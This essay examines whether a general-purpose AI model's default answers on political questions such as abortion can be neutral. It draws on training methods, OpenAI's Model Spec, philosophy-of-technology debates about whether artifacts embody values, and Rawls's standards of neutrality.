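# Can the Default Values of a General-Purpose AI Model Be Politically Neutral?

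## What a default is and why a model cannot avoid having one

A general-purpose AI model is a program, today mainly a language model, that handles almost any task a person can put into words, such as drafting letters, writing software, explaining tax rules or answering questions about politics. The best-known examples are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI. People often ask such a model a political question without telling it how to answer, and it still responds. A model's default is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said how it should behave.

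More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them ask the same few models the same questions, so a slight tilt in one default can reach a very large audience. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) cites research in which AI-generated messages influenced people's attitudes on gun control and climate action. Governments and developers have begun to promise neutrality. A US executive order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from federal contracts, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, and OpenAI has made objectivity a default for its models. Whether anyone can keep such a promise depends first on where defaults come from.

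### How a default arises

A language model begins as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through it, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word somewhat more probable. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet have a settled manner of answering. Given "Should abortion be legal?", it may continue with a campaign speech, a forum argument or the next item of an opinion survey, depending on what the training text makes likely. Frazier (2026), an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, notes that a lab's choice of data may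 alter a model's outputs. For example, leaving out the forums and adding court judgments changes how likely each continuation is.

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers usually start with sample conversations, from which the model learns to reply to a question instead of adding another one. Then, in reinforcement learning, they score answers the model produces and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the people who compare draft answers on abortion regularly prefer the one that lays out both sides, the model will learn to do that, quite possibly on euthanasia too, even if nobody rated an answer about euthanasia. The same procedure will produce a model that gives verdicts if the raters prefer them.

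Anthropic relies partly on a written document, which it calls a constitution. During training, Claude criticises and revises its own responses against the document's principles, so human feedback is not the only guide (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed its use both in learning from examples and in reinforcement learning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". This moves some of the decisions from raters to drafters, who also have to choose what to include. For the 2023 version, Anthropic chose to draw principles from sources that included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026).

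The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. It might give today's date, ask for short answers, or tell the model not to share its views on election candidates. A system prompt changes only the text that the model is continuing, not the model's parameters, so a company can rewrite it in minutes without new training. The model's developer can add instructions, and so can an outside business that builds, say, a homework helper on top of the model. Users typically don't see either set. In what follows, the instructions that OpenAI puts into ChatGPT count as part of ChatGPT's default, and the homework company's instructions count as a departure from it.

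### How users and businesses can change it

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules rank highest. No message can override them, and they mostly forbid things, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of the business, which OpenAI calls the developer, and then those of the user. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

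Much of the rest of the Spec consists of defaults, which come in two strengths. A hint from the user is enough to override a guideline, so asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts objectivity in this stronger group, arguing that a model's factual stance should not drift unless someone asks for it. So the model should give a user whose earlier chats sound conservative the same answer on abortion as everyone else, but it should make the case for a ban if a user asks it to.

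OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five general values but kept this part. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, and that the model still should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

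One worked example in the 2025 text shows how far an override can go. A business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. Under OpenAI's rules, the correct response is an unqualified no, supported by an argument. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know that the business has replaced the usual stance. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, under which businesses, called "operators", may make reasonable product decisions without having to justify them.

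The default matters even though instructions can change it. A user who does not know that a different instruction would have produced a different answer has little reason to give one, and a user on somebody else's app may not be able to.

### Settled facts, disputed facts and conflicts of values

Political questions differ in what it would take to answer them, and people who complain about bias often don't distinguish between the different kinds. Abortion raises questions of every kind.

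"Does having an abortion cause breast cancer?" is a question of settled fact. Campaigners have fought over it, but large studies that followed women over time found no such link, so a model that presented the two answers as equally supported would create a false balance. "How much does a ban reduce the number of abortions?" is a question of disputed fact. It has a true answer, and better data on travel and on abortion pills sent by post would bring researchers closer to it. At present researchers can reasonably disagree, so a good reply gives the range of estimates and explains why they differ.

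Two people can agree on every medical and statistical finding about abortion and still disagree about whether it should be legal, because one believes that a fetus has a claim to life from conception and the other believes that a woman's authority over her own body outweighs any such claim. In this report, a "contested question" is one like this, on which informed people disagree at least partly because their values differ.

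Real questions tend to mix different kinds of claims. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions to test its own models, covering 100 topics, each from five political perspectives. One of these questions, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, is how a society that does not trust women with decisions about having children can say it stands for family values. The question contains a premise about what some people believe, an accusation of hypocrisy and a position on abortion, and the model has to choose which of these to address.

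How to sort questions into those with one reasonable answer and those with several is open to dispute. OpenAI tells its models to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", wherever there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Its example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, is uncontroversial. But many opponents of abortion see no moral ambiguity in it, and neither do many defenders. Treating abortion as a question with valid perspectives on each side therefore means disagreeing with both groups about what kind of question it is.

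### One question, five replies

Suppose, then, that a user types "Should abortion be legal?" and nothing else. A model can respond in at least five ways.

| What the model does | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Refuses | "I don't discuss political topics." |
| Changes the subject | "Abortion law varies a great deal between countries, and I can tell you what the rules are where you live." |
| Sets out both sides | "Supporters of legal abortion argue that a woman must be able to decide what happens in her own body, while opponents argue that the fetus is a human life that the law should protect." |
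| Reports majority opinion | "Most adults in the United States tell pollsters that abortion should be legal in all or most cases." |
| Gives a verdict | "Yes, abortion should be legal, because no government should force a woman to continue a pregnancy." |

A voter trying to think through a ballot measure would find a refusal useless, however cautious it looks. Anthropic has some sympathy with that complaint, and Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". OpenAI also objects on political grounds, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. This seems too strong as a claim about any single refusal. Refusing to discuss abortion leaves a total ban undisturbed in El Salvador and legal abortion undisturbed in Canada, and it is hard to see what single agenda that would serve. The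 objection has more force against a pattern of refusals. A model that declines to discuss abortion but readily discusses the death penalty is working from a list of untouchable subjects, and people with a grievance about a listed subject can fairly ask who drew up the list.

The reply that changes the subject is accurate and may be useful, but the user asked what the law should be and the model offered to explain what it is. Activists on either side would call this evasion. OpenAI gives a starker example, in which a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square and the model describes a historic landmark and a symbol of national unity, leaving out the 1989 massacre. Every statement in such an answer can be true, because the slant comes entirely from which facts the model includes.

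Most people who ask for a neutral model probably want it to set out both sides. But someone who believes that abortion kills a child will object that such a reply treats a grave wrong as one opinion among others, and someone who regards abortion as a basic right will object that it puts the right up for debate. Neither would accept a both-sides reply about slavery. The sample's wording is also a problem, because it puts supporters first and uses "fetus" where many opponents would write "unborn child". It also leaves out the many people who would allow abortion up to some week of pregnancy and forbid it afterwards, although many abortion laws do this.

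A developer that has its model report majority opinion, instead of choosing a position itself, still has to choose which public to count. The sample reply uses Americans. A model that went by the user's own country would report a majority for legal abortion in France and a majority against it in Nigeria. People in the minority can also object that majority opinion does not settle what should be done, and that majorities have supported laws that almost everyone now condemns.

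A verdict will anger people who hold the opposite view, and the model could just as easily have said no. Some people who agree with the verdict may also object, because they do not want a company in California settling the matter for millions of people.

### Whether a developer can decline to choose

A model is a mathematical function that takes any text as input and assigns probabilities to the possible outputs. The question about abortion, with no instructions attached, is one such input, so the model has some response to it, or some mixture of responses, which could include an empty reply. A developer might still hope to let something else determine the response.

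A developer could try to avoid choosing a default by leaving it to the pretraining text, but the developer selected that text. The developer could also leave it to chance. In a joking sample reply from OpenAI to a user who insists that the model pick a side, the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and lands on yes. As a policy for abortion, a coin flip would give every user a verdict, and somebody would have decided that yes and no deserve equal odds and that "until the twelfth week" deserves none. Or the model could leave it to the user, by asking for the user's view first or guessing it from past conversations. Asking avoids the question, at least until the user replies, and guessing makes the default an echo of the user's views, which OpenAI has ruled out. Both are rules about what to do before the user has given an instruction, so both are defaults.

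A more intelligent model also seems unlikely to find the right answer unaided, and OpenAI rejects the idea that it would. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. But what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on decisions about values, and intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make.

Much of a model's behaviour is not deliberately chosen. OpenAI admits that its models do not fully match the Spec, because training lags behind revisions of the text, can teach things that contradict it, cannot cover every situation, and may carry what a model learns in one setting over to another in unexpected ways. A model could develop a lean on abortion this way without any employee wanting it. But people still chose the data, the raters and the rules, and they chose to release the result. Stanford HAI says of design in general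 that humans make countless decisions about data and responses, each of which can introduce a bias.

A default can be unavoidable without being biased. A football referee cannot avoid making decisions, since letting play continue is a decision, but spectators can tell fair referees from crooked ones because they know who the two teams are, which incidents call for a ruling, and what the rule book says. For a model's default, all three are in doubt. The parties might be America's Democrats and Republicans, the two camps on abortion and everyone in between, or the populations of countries that disagree with one another. The questions might be only the contested ones, or also factual ones that have become political. The standard might concern the rules the model follows, the intentions of the people who trained it, or the effect of its answers on the public. Anyone asking whether a default can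 be neutral therefore has to specify the parties, the questions, and the standard.

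## The claim that technology is neutral, tested on model defaults

Someone could try to avoid all three choices by arguing that artifacts carry no moral or political values and only their uses do. Philosophers call this the technology-neutrality thesis. On this view, a knife can peel an orange or kill a person but is itself neither good nor evil. If the thesis is true, ChatGPT's default reply about abortion cannot favour a side, whatever the reply contains, and any complaint should go to the person who asked for it or acted on it.

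Few philosophers of technology accept that technology is neutral, but many other people do. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the fullest defence in a 2014 paper that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

### Where in an artifact the values are

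By a value, Pitt means somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly as follows:

1. Artifacts contain values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
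3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

In support of step 2, Pitt imagines the drawing of a road bridge and asks a critic to point to the value in it. The critic can point to the bridge's height, but the drawing contains many other numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one of them as moral and the rest as engineering. Pitt can't find the values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks and stones and asks of the values, "do they have colors?"

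Pitt includes the words "trivial sense" because he concedes that values shape what engineers build. An engineer who chooses between a safe way of casting a ceiling and a cheaper, less proven one has to weigh cost against safety, and the ceiling reflects that choice. Pitt finds this uninteresting because every human decision involves values.

Step 2 looks doubtful for models, even if it holds for bridges, because a model answers questions. An investigator can ask it "Should abortion be legal?" a thousand times and count the verdicts, much as someone can work out a thermostat's setting by watching when the heating comes on. This is possible even though a model's parameters suit Pitt's argument even better than a blueprint does, since nobody could point to one of those numbers and call it the model's view of abortion.

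Pitt could respond that the count reveals a tendency to print certain words, which is not an endorsement, because only people endorse things. Miller objects that this risks winning the argument by definition. He prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Post-training, with its raters and scores, fits that definition almost literally. Heyndels disagrees with Pitt on different grounds, arguing that values such as fairness and loyalty are things people endorse, not the endorsements themselves. On this view, one can ask whether a model's answers go against fairness without first settling whether a model can endorse anything.

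Miller also attacks step 1, arguing that values in technology often work because nobody notices them. City benches with bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about the bars. Heyndels thinks this objection fails, and he seems to be right, because somebody may still be able to identify a value that most people overlook. A person who cannot program can't tell whether the social network X boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer with access to the code could find out. Similarly, a user may have no chance of spotting a model's lean from one conversation, while an auditor with ten thousand conversations might.

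### What the Long Island bridges can still show

Pitt used the blueprint to reply to the political theorist Langdon Winner. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), Winner argued that people sometimes settle a dispute by building something, and that some technologies call for a particular form of power.

Winner's best-known example of settling a dispute through technology is the set of some 200 low overpasses that Robert Moses put across Long Island's parkways. Moses was the official who built many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s on. Following Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner said that Moses kept the overpasses low so that buses could not pass underneath, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the beaches. If so, Moses decided who could go to the beach without having to win a vote.

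Winner's example of the tomato harvester, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to have wanted small farms gone. According to an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), large farms could afford the machine and picked far more tomatoes with it, which pushed the price down. The large farms still gained overall, but small farms had to pick more tomatoes with their older methods to earn the same income.

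Winner's example of a technology that calls for a form of power was nuclear energy, which seems to need a central authority able to guard it and police the people around it. According to *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999), Winner allowed that a technology may strictly require a social arrangement or may only be strongly compatible with it. In an exchange on a historians' mailing list that includes Berry (2015), James Sumner calls the nuclear case stronger than the bridge example, which takes up three paragraphs of Winner's article.

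General-purpose models look like a case of strong compatibility. Training a large one takes so much money and computing power that few organisations can do it, and those that do set the defaults for everyone else. But this arrangement isn't strictly necessary. Some developers publish their models' parameters so that others can retrain the default, and a company could offer new users a choice of defaults when they sign up. This half of Winner's argument is about who gets to choose a default, and is no reason to expect the choice to favour the left or the right.

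The bridges are the more useful comparison for a political lean, but later research has cast doubt on the story. Joerges traced it to two interviews that Caro conducted almost half a century after the event, with a regional planner and an engineer who had worked for Moses, and found no earlier source. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways, so Black New Yorkers had other ways to reach the beaches. Parks officials across the United States also kept buses and trucks off parkways, which they saw as long, thin parks for pleasure driving. Joerges found one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a heated debate. Since buses and trucks could not legally use the Long Island parkways, there was little reason to spend money raising 200 bridges for them.

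The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges in the same journal and printed a timetable for buses to Jones Beach, the main beach in the story. Berry recalls that they had thought of publishing the timetable on its own as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But in his reply, *Scams cannot be busted*, Joerges (1999) also quotes their view that nobody has established Moses's true intentions and that the story is "a form of urban legend". Joerges answered that he had never offered a definitive version himself.

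More recently, Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, measured the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on other parkways of the period, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. The Southern State's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* puts their average eastbound clearance at 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. Campanella agrees with Joerges that the general ban on buses had nothing to do with race, but he thinks Caro was probably right about the bridges, as Braverman (2017) reports in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, replies that low bridges do not prove a racial motive. It cites a bus company's 1937 schedule with several daily routes from Flushing to Jones Beach, and argues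 that most of the people the bridges could have excluded at the time were working-class whites.

The bridges were unusually low, and a low bridge stops a tall bus whatever its builder intended. But they did not close the beach, and Moses's motive remains uncertain. This may not matter for refuting Pitt, who says that artifacts *cannot* embody values. Heyndels points out that a merely possible racist bridge is enough to refute that claim. But if Pitt is wrong, it follows only that some artifacts can carry values, and hammers may still be neutral. Winner's bridges, real or imaginary, therefore cannot show that every model's default has a political lean.

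Joerges concludes that the power of built things lies in the rules about who may use them and hardly ever in their shape. A regulation already kept buses off the parkways, and the bridges at most reinforced it. A model has rules of this kind too. Its instructions are ranked, so the owner of a homework app can overrule the app's users. Someone who studied only the model's parameters would miss these rules.

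### Features with no other justification

Miller takes no side on the history of the bridges. What he wants is a general test for when an artifact embodies a value, and he proposes that it does if it meets three conditions together:

- it has a function that involves a value;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- those features have no other reasonable justification.

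The bars on a city bench meet the conditions, at least if nobody can think of another good reason for them. The Long Island bridges are harder to judge, because the historians are in effect disagreeing about the last condition, whether the design has another good justification. Joerges offers the custom of keeping buses off parkways and the cost of building higher bridges. Campanella's measurements weaken this justification, because officials elsewhere followed the same custom and still built higher.

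Most features of a default answer will have some other justification. A model may refuse to discuss elections because its developer wants to protect whoever is in office, or because the developer fears that the model will get a polling date wrong. A model's use of "fetus" may reflect sympathy for abortion rights, or may just follow medical usage. A clearer case would be a model that writes a flattering poem about one party's candidate but declines to write one about the other party's. Neither style nor caution, which would apply equally to both, can explain that difference. Matched pairs of requests are therefore a better way to apply Miller's test to a model than single answers. Since Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, a default that fails it could still embody a value.

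Miller also answers Pitt's charge of triviality by pointing out that artifacts last. Moses built the parkways when segregation was common and many scientists took eugenics seriously. Opinion has since changed a great deal, but the bridges still stand. Similarly, the New York subway would be accessible to wheelchair users today if its builders had planned for that, and making it accessible now would mean digging up much of the system.

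This argument applies poorly to models, because developers replace them often and can change a system prompt even more quickly. A default's influence comes from repetition rather than durability. A newspaper editor who decides to print "unborn child" reaches that paper's readers, but if a developer's raters prefer the phrase, it may appear in school essays, letters to councillors and summaries of court rulings, for people who never chose a source that uses it. Pitt could still call this an ordinary human decision with a large audience. That seems fair, but people care whether the default is neutral mostly because the audience is so large.

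### Functions and intentions

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with how he gets there. Miller had argued that no one can cleanly separate a message from the material that carries it: a "danger" sign promotes safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights. Heyndels replies on Pitt's behalf that a message may well need paint and metal, but the paint and metal are still indifferent to it. His own argument starts from what kind of thing an artifact is:

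1. Artifacts are products of intentional design, with functions that may be intended or unintended.
2. Researchers can identify both kinds of function empirically.
3. If they can identify functions, they can identify moral values from artifacts.
4. So Pitt is wrong that nobody can identify values from artifacts.

Step 1 rests on the idea that a physical description of an object omits some facts about it. A complete list of a hammer's weights and lengths would not include the fact that it is a bad hammer, because whether a hammer is good or bad depends on what hammers are for. Heyndels supports step 2 by appealing to working sciences. Biologists find out what hearts do for animals, and anthropologists can discover that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, even if nobody in the tribe intended that.

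The argument depends mostly on step 3. A neutralist (someone who defends Pitt's thesis) can accept that a bench's purpose is to keep homeless people from sleeping on it and still attribute the cruelty to the council that ordered it. Heyndels replies that there is enough evidence to say an artifact embodies a bad value when its original purpose is bad and people mostly use it for that purpose. By this point the two sides may agree on all the facts about the bench, and their disagreement is almost entirely about what "embody" means.

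The distinction between intended and unintended functions matters more for models. OpenAI has published its intention that its models be objective, so that part of the design is public. An unintended political lean would be more like the HP camera, discussed by both Miller and Heyndels, that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Presumably no one at HP planned this, and no design document would have revealed it; people discovered it by using the camera. Heyndels says that such a product is unfair whatever its makers intended, and that their ignorance can be culpable when they release something new to many people.

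Michael Klenk (2021) had already found a weakness in accounts that rest on designers' intentions. He was criticizing a theory by Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, on which sea dikes embody safety because engineers designed them for safety. As Heyndels reports the objection, if the designer's intention fixed an artifact's value, that value could not change after the artifact left the designer's hands. But the values that artifacts embody do sometimes change, so the designer's intention cannot be what fixes them. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people later used it for that. Heyndels responds by counting later users' purposes as well as the designer's.

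Klenk's objection is a problem for a developer who says "we meant it to be neutral". A sincere intention does not guarantee a neutral result, and people may come to rely on a model sold as a coding assistant for advice on how to vote. It is also unclear whose intention would count. Pitt asks whether the football stadium at Virginia Tech holds the values of the university's president, who sees prestige in it, or of the players, who see a route to a professional career. Historians still disagree about the intentions of one man, Robert Moses, and a model's default is the work of executives, drafters, engineers and many raters, who may have wanted different things.

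Heyndels mentions another version of the neutrality thesis, weaker than Pitt's and more interesting for politics, which says that artifacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. He doubts that anyone can make sense of adding values up this way, let alone show that the total is always zero. Still, a reply that sets out both sides of the abortion debate is an attempt at something like this. It is full of moral claims, and it is neutral only if the claims on each side balance. On this version, a developer might or might not achieve neutrality, whereas for Pitt every tool is automatically neutral.

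### What it costs to leave a default

The arguments so far look for values inside the artifact. David Morrow looks at what an artifact does to people's choices. IEET gives his definition of neutrality, which is unusually exact. A technology is neutral if its invention can have bad consequences only when people have vicious preferences about its use, or when decent people use it in ignorance. (A matching clause covers good consequences.) Morrow then argues that some technologies fail this standard:

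1. People choose roughly by weighing costs against benefits.
2. A new technology makes some options cheaper, so people choose those options more often.
3. Some of these choices do little harm one at a time and great harm in aggregate, even though the people making them have decent preferences.
4. So a technology can have bad consequences that do not come from its users' vices, and it is not neutral.

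One of Morrow's examples is fishing. A man with a rod can hardly overfish a sea, but industrial trawlers make overfishing cheap, and each crew has a reason to take a little more than its share. The IEET essay questions whether this excuses the crews, since a fisherman who knows that the stock is collapsing and goes on overfishing seems to deserve some blame. That is a serious difficulty for Morrow, because his definition already sets aside harm that people do in ignorance, and the harm a fisherman does knowingly comes from something close to vice.

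A model's default may illustrate Morrow's point better than trawlers do. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks for help with an essay on abortion and gets an answer that frames the whole question as one of medical privacy. Accepting that framing takes no effort. The student could get another by typing one more sentence, but would first have to suspect that another existed. Hardly anyone would call the student vicious, but the student is ignorant, so Morrow's definition as it stands would still classify the technology as neutral. IEET, however, suggests that only blameworthy ignorance should count, and it is hard to see what this student did wrong. If a million students do the same, one framing gains ground even though none of them argued for it.

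The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general case about defaults in their book *Nudge* (2008). A school cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what children take. An employer has to decide what happens to new staff who never return the pension form, and many more of them save if the employer enrols them automatically. Some arrangement is unavoidable and every arrangement affects what people choose, so the person in charge influences them whether or not they want to. Miller uses the idea of nudging against Pitt's remark that machines "don't make you do anything". He says smartphones lure their owners into using them rather than forcing them to.

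People tend to keep defaults because changing them takes effort, because they put it off, and because many take the default to be a recommendation. On a pension form, the recommendation is only implied, since the employer has not said that saving is wise. A chatbot's default is given as an answer to the user's question, so it takes the form of advice.

### The reply from steerability

Neutralists have a good answer to much of this, based on steerability, which is how far users and businesses can move a model away from its default. The same parameters that produce a both-sides reply on abortion will also produce a sermon against it or a campaign speech for it, so neither view is built into the model itself. The default is just a starting position, like that of the driver's seat in a new car, which has to be somewhere on its rails but can be moved by the driver.

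A user can also change a model's default behaviour with a sentence of ordinary language, which makes it easier to adjust than almost any earlier technology. Bus passengers could not change the height of Moses's bridges. OpenAI publishes the rules on which instructions a user can override. An adult who has read the model's answer can doubt it, check it, or ask for the best case on the other side. Pitt thinks that people who blame machines are usually looking for an excuse, and there is some truth in that. Somebody who pastes a one-sided answer into a newsletter without reading it has behaved badly, and "the chatbot wrote it" is a poor defence. On this view, users are responsible for the politics of what the model writes because they could have asked for something else.

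This reply seems right for answers that a user has deliberately steered. If a priest asks for a sermon against abortion and gets one, the sermon's politics come from the priest. Counting the sermon as evidence of bias in the model would be as strange as blaming a typewriter for what someone typed on it. The reply is harder to defend for answers that nobody steered.

Unlike a knife lying in a drawer, a model can state a political position, such as "Yes, abortion should be legal", in response to a question that contains none. Heyndels allows the neutralist to separate a danger sign from the words on it, and the neutralist can likewise say that the chips and the screen are neutral whatever words they display. But even if values belong only to people, the position in the model's answer must come from someone. It did not come from the user, who only asked a question, so it must come from the people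 who wrote the training text and the people who selected it, rated the drafts and released the result. The neutralist can therefore keep the thesis that artifacts are neutral, but only by moving responsibility for the default towards the developer, when the aim was to place it with the user.

This works only against defaults that take a side. A reply that lays out the main positions also has content, but that content may not favour anyone. But steering does little to correct omissions. Someone who has never heard of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and gets a reply that leaves it out, has no way of knowing to ask about it. Steering requires some idea of the alternatives, which the users who most need a fuller answer are the least likely to have.

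A model also differs from a knife in having defaults. A cook decides where the knife cuts, but a model answers before the user has made any political decision, and if Thaler and Sunstein's findings carry over, most users will never make one. That is an inference from cafeterias and pension forms, and the comparison is imperfect. An employee deals with the pension form once, while a chatbot user can object after every reply, and many do. But asking a follow-up question doesn't change the default. A user who replies "what about late abortions?" has moved the conversation to a new topic, which the model will also handle by default.

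The car seat example also gives the neutralist less support than it seems to. Heyndels cites work on cars that were designed around men's bodies and harm women as a result. A woman can move the seat forward, but that doesn't change the rest of the design. Models may have a similar limit. A user can ask for the case against abortion and get it, but the arguments might still be weaker than the ones the model gives for the other side. Steerability alone doesn't rule this out, so it needs to be tested.

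Developers and users can share some of the responsibility for a default, and Pitt is too quick to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity that belongs to the user or to nobody. Miller notes that people also use the claim that tools are neutral as an excuse, as when arms dealers disown what their customers do. The easier a developer makes it to change the default, and the more plainly it tells users that they can, the more responsibility it can reasonably expect them to take. It can expect less if it hides the setting or lets a business lock it.

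If all tools are neutral, as Pitt's thesis holds, then a model that sets out both sides of the abortion debate is no more neutral than one that answers every such question by campaigning for one side. Anyone who sees a political difference between those two models needs a different idea of neutrality, one that compares how they treat people on opposing sides. Political philosophers, including John Rawls and Joseph Raz, have debated that idea mostly as it applies to governments.

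## What political neutrality could mean, and the argument that it is impossible

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked in what sense a state could be neutral among citizens who disagree about religion and morality, and distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) brings these three standards into the debate about AI models. A default could meet one standard and fail another, so anyone who claims that neutrality is impossible has to say which standard a default cannot meet.

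### Rawls's three standards

A default is procedurally neutral if the model follows rules that appeal to no contested value. Rudisill explains in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* that such rules may rest on no values at all, or on values that everyone concerned shares. For example, two football captains who toss a coin to decide who kicks off need to agree only that chance is fair.

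A default is neutral in aim if the people who shaped it did not intend to favour a side. Rawls thought a state should be neutral in this sense and not design its laws and institutions to promote any particular "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole outlook on what is good and right, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism.

A default is neutral in effect if it does not advantage either side, whatever anyone intended. If a million people ask a model about abortion, its answers should not shift overall support toward either side.

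Rawls thought that no state could be neutral in effect. For example, even a school that only teaches children their rights will make some of them less likely to stay in a sect that depends on their not knowing those rights, and a just society can hardly do without schools. Dai and Xiao report that Rawls concluded it was futile to try to counteract such influences. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten 2012) shows that hardly any policy is neutral in effect, and that even the basic liberties are not. Dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers in a free country whom they would keep if people could not leave them.

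Rawls held that his theory was neutral in aim but accepted that it was not neutral in procedure, because its principles express substantive values. Rudisill, however, considers it procedurally neutral because it starts from ideas that democratic citizens already share.

A chatbot cannot imprison people as a state can, so its developer may not owe anyone the neutrality that a government owes its citizens. Patten thinks fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, hold that the abstract principles apply to AI developers too, but add that American companies have free-speech rights of their own. A developer with few rivals and hundreds of millions of users probably falls somewhere between a government and a newspaper columnist. The definitions of neutrality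 apply to developers in any case, and the developer's task is easier in one respect. A legislature that does nothing about abortion still leaves the existing law in place, whereas a model can describe several positions without adopting any.

Neutrality of aim is a weak standard on its own. Patten imagines legislators who give the majority's religion official status only because they expect this to make citizens respect the state more. They have no idea whether the religion is true. Their ultimate aim favours no religion, yet establishing a church is a clear departure from neutrality. A developer could do something similar by training its model to defend legal abortion because most paying customers like that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a stricter standard that forbids favouritism as a means as well as an end.

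Patten instead prefers neutrality of treatment, which compares what each side receives. A philanthropist supporting two good causes treats them neutrally by giving both the same sum, not by giving whatever sums would make them equally successful. A town that opens its field to any team likewise treats softball and cricket players neutrally, even if it has too few cricketers for a game. For models, this comes close to even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposing sides the same depth, engagement and quality of help. It constrains what the model does, whatever the motive or the result, so it belongs with neutrality of procedure.

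### Different verdicts on the same reply

Suppose a model answers "Should abortion be legal?" by setting out the case for each side at equal length, without taking a side. The reply is neutral in procedure because the rule behind it takes no position on abortion. It is also neutral in aim if the developer only wanted users to hear both cases. Now suppose that most users favour legal abortion and have seldom met a careful argument against it, while the users who oppose it have heard both cases many times. The reply will probably persuade more users to oppose legal abortion than to support it, so it would not be neutral in effect.

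A developer who wanted a reply about abortion to cause no net change in users' opinions could test drafts on thousands of users and weaken the arguments against abortion until equal numbers moved each way. The reply would be neutral in effect, and arguably in aim, since the developer wants neither side to gain. It would not be neutral in procedure, because the developer would have weakened only one side's arguments.

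A third developer, who opposes abortion, might choose the plain both-sides reply because tests showed that it helps opponents of abortion. Users would see the same words that the well-meaning developer's model would have given them, but the reply would not be neutral in aim. Users therefore can't tell from the text of a reply alone whether it is neutral in aim.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

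Fisher and colleagues presented their paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, without committing themselves to one of Rawls's standards, and argue that no AI model can fully achieve it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility.
2. The middle of a political spectrum is also a position.
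3. Inaction favours the stronger side.
4. Nobody can verify either intentions or consequences.
5. Training data and human raters carry bias.

The premise about tolerance is true. A model that gives both sides of the abortion debate a hearing relies on the assumption that both deserve one. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who points out that anyone who argues for neutral politics is arguing for one conception of politics against others, such as theocracy. But the reasons for being neutral need not be neutral themselves. In an example of Patten's, the United States stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. Its motive is not neutral, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. So the premise rules out neutrality of procedure only in its most ambitious form, in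 which the rules rest on no values. Rules can still rest on values that both camps share, and the premise has no bearing on neutrality of aim or effect. Fisher and colleagues concede something close to this later in the paper, where they allow that a neutral kind of justification may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

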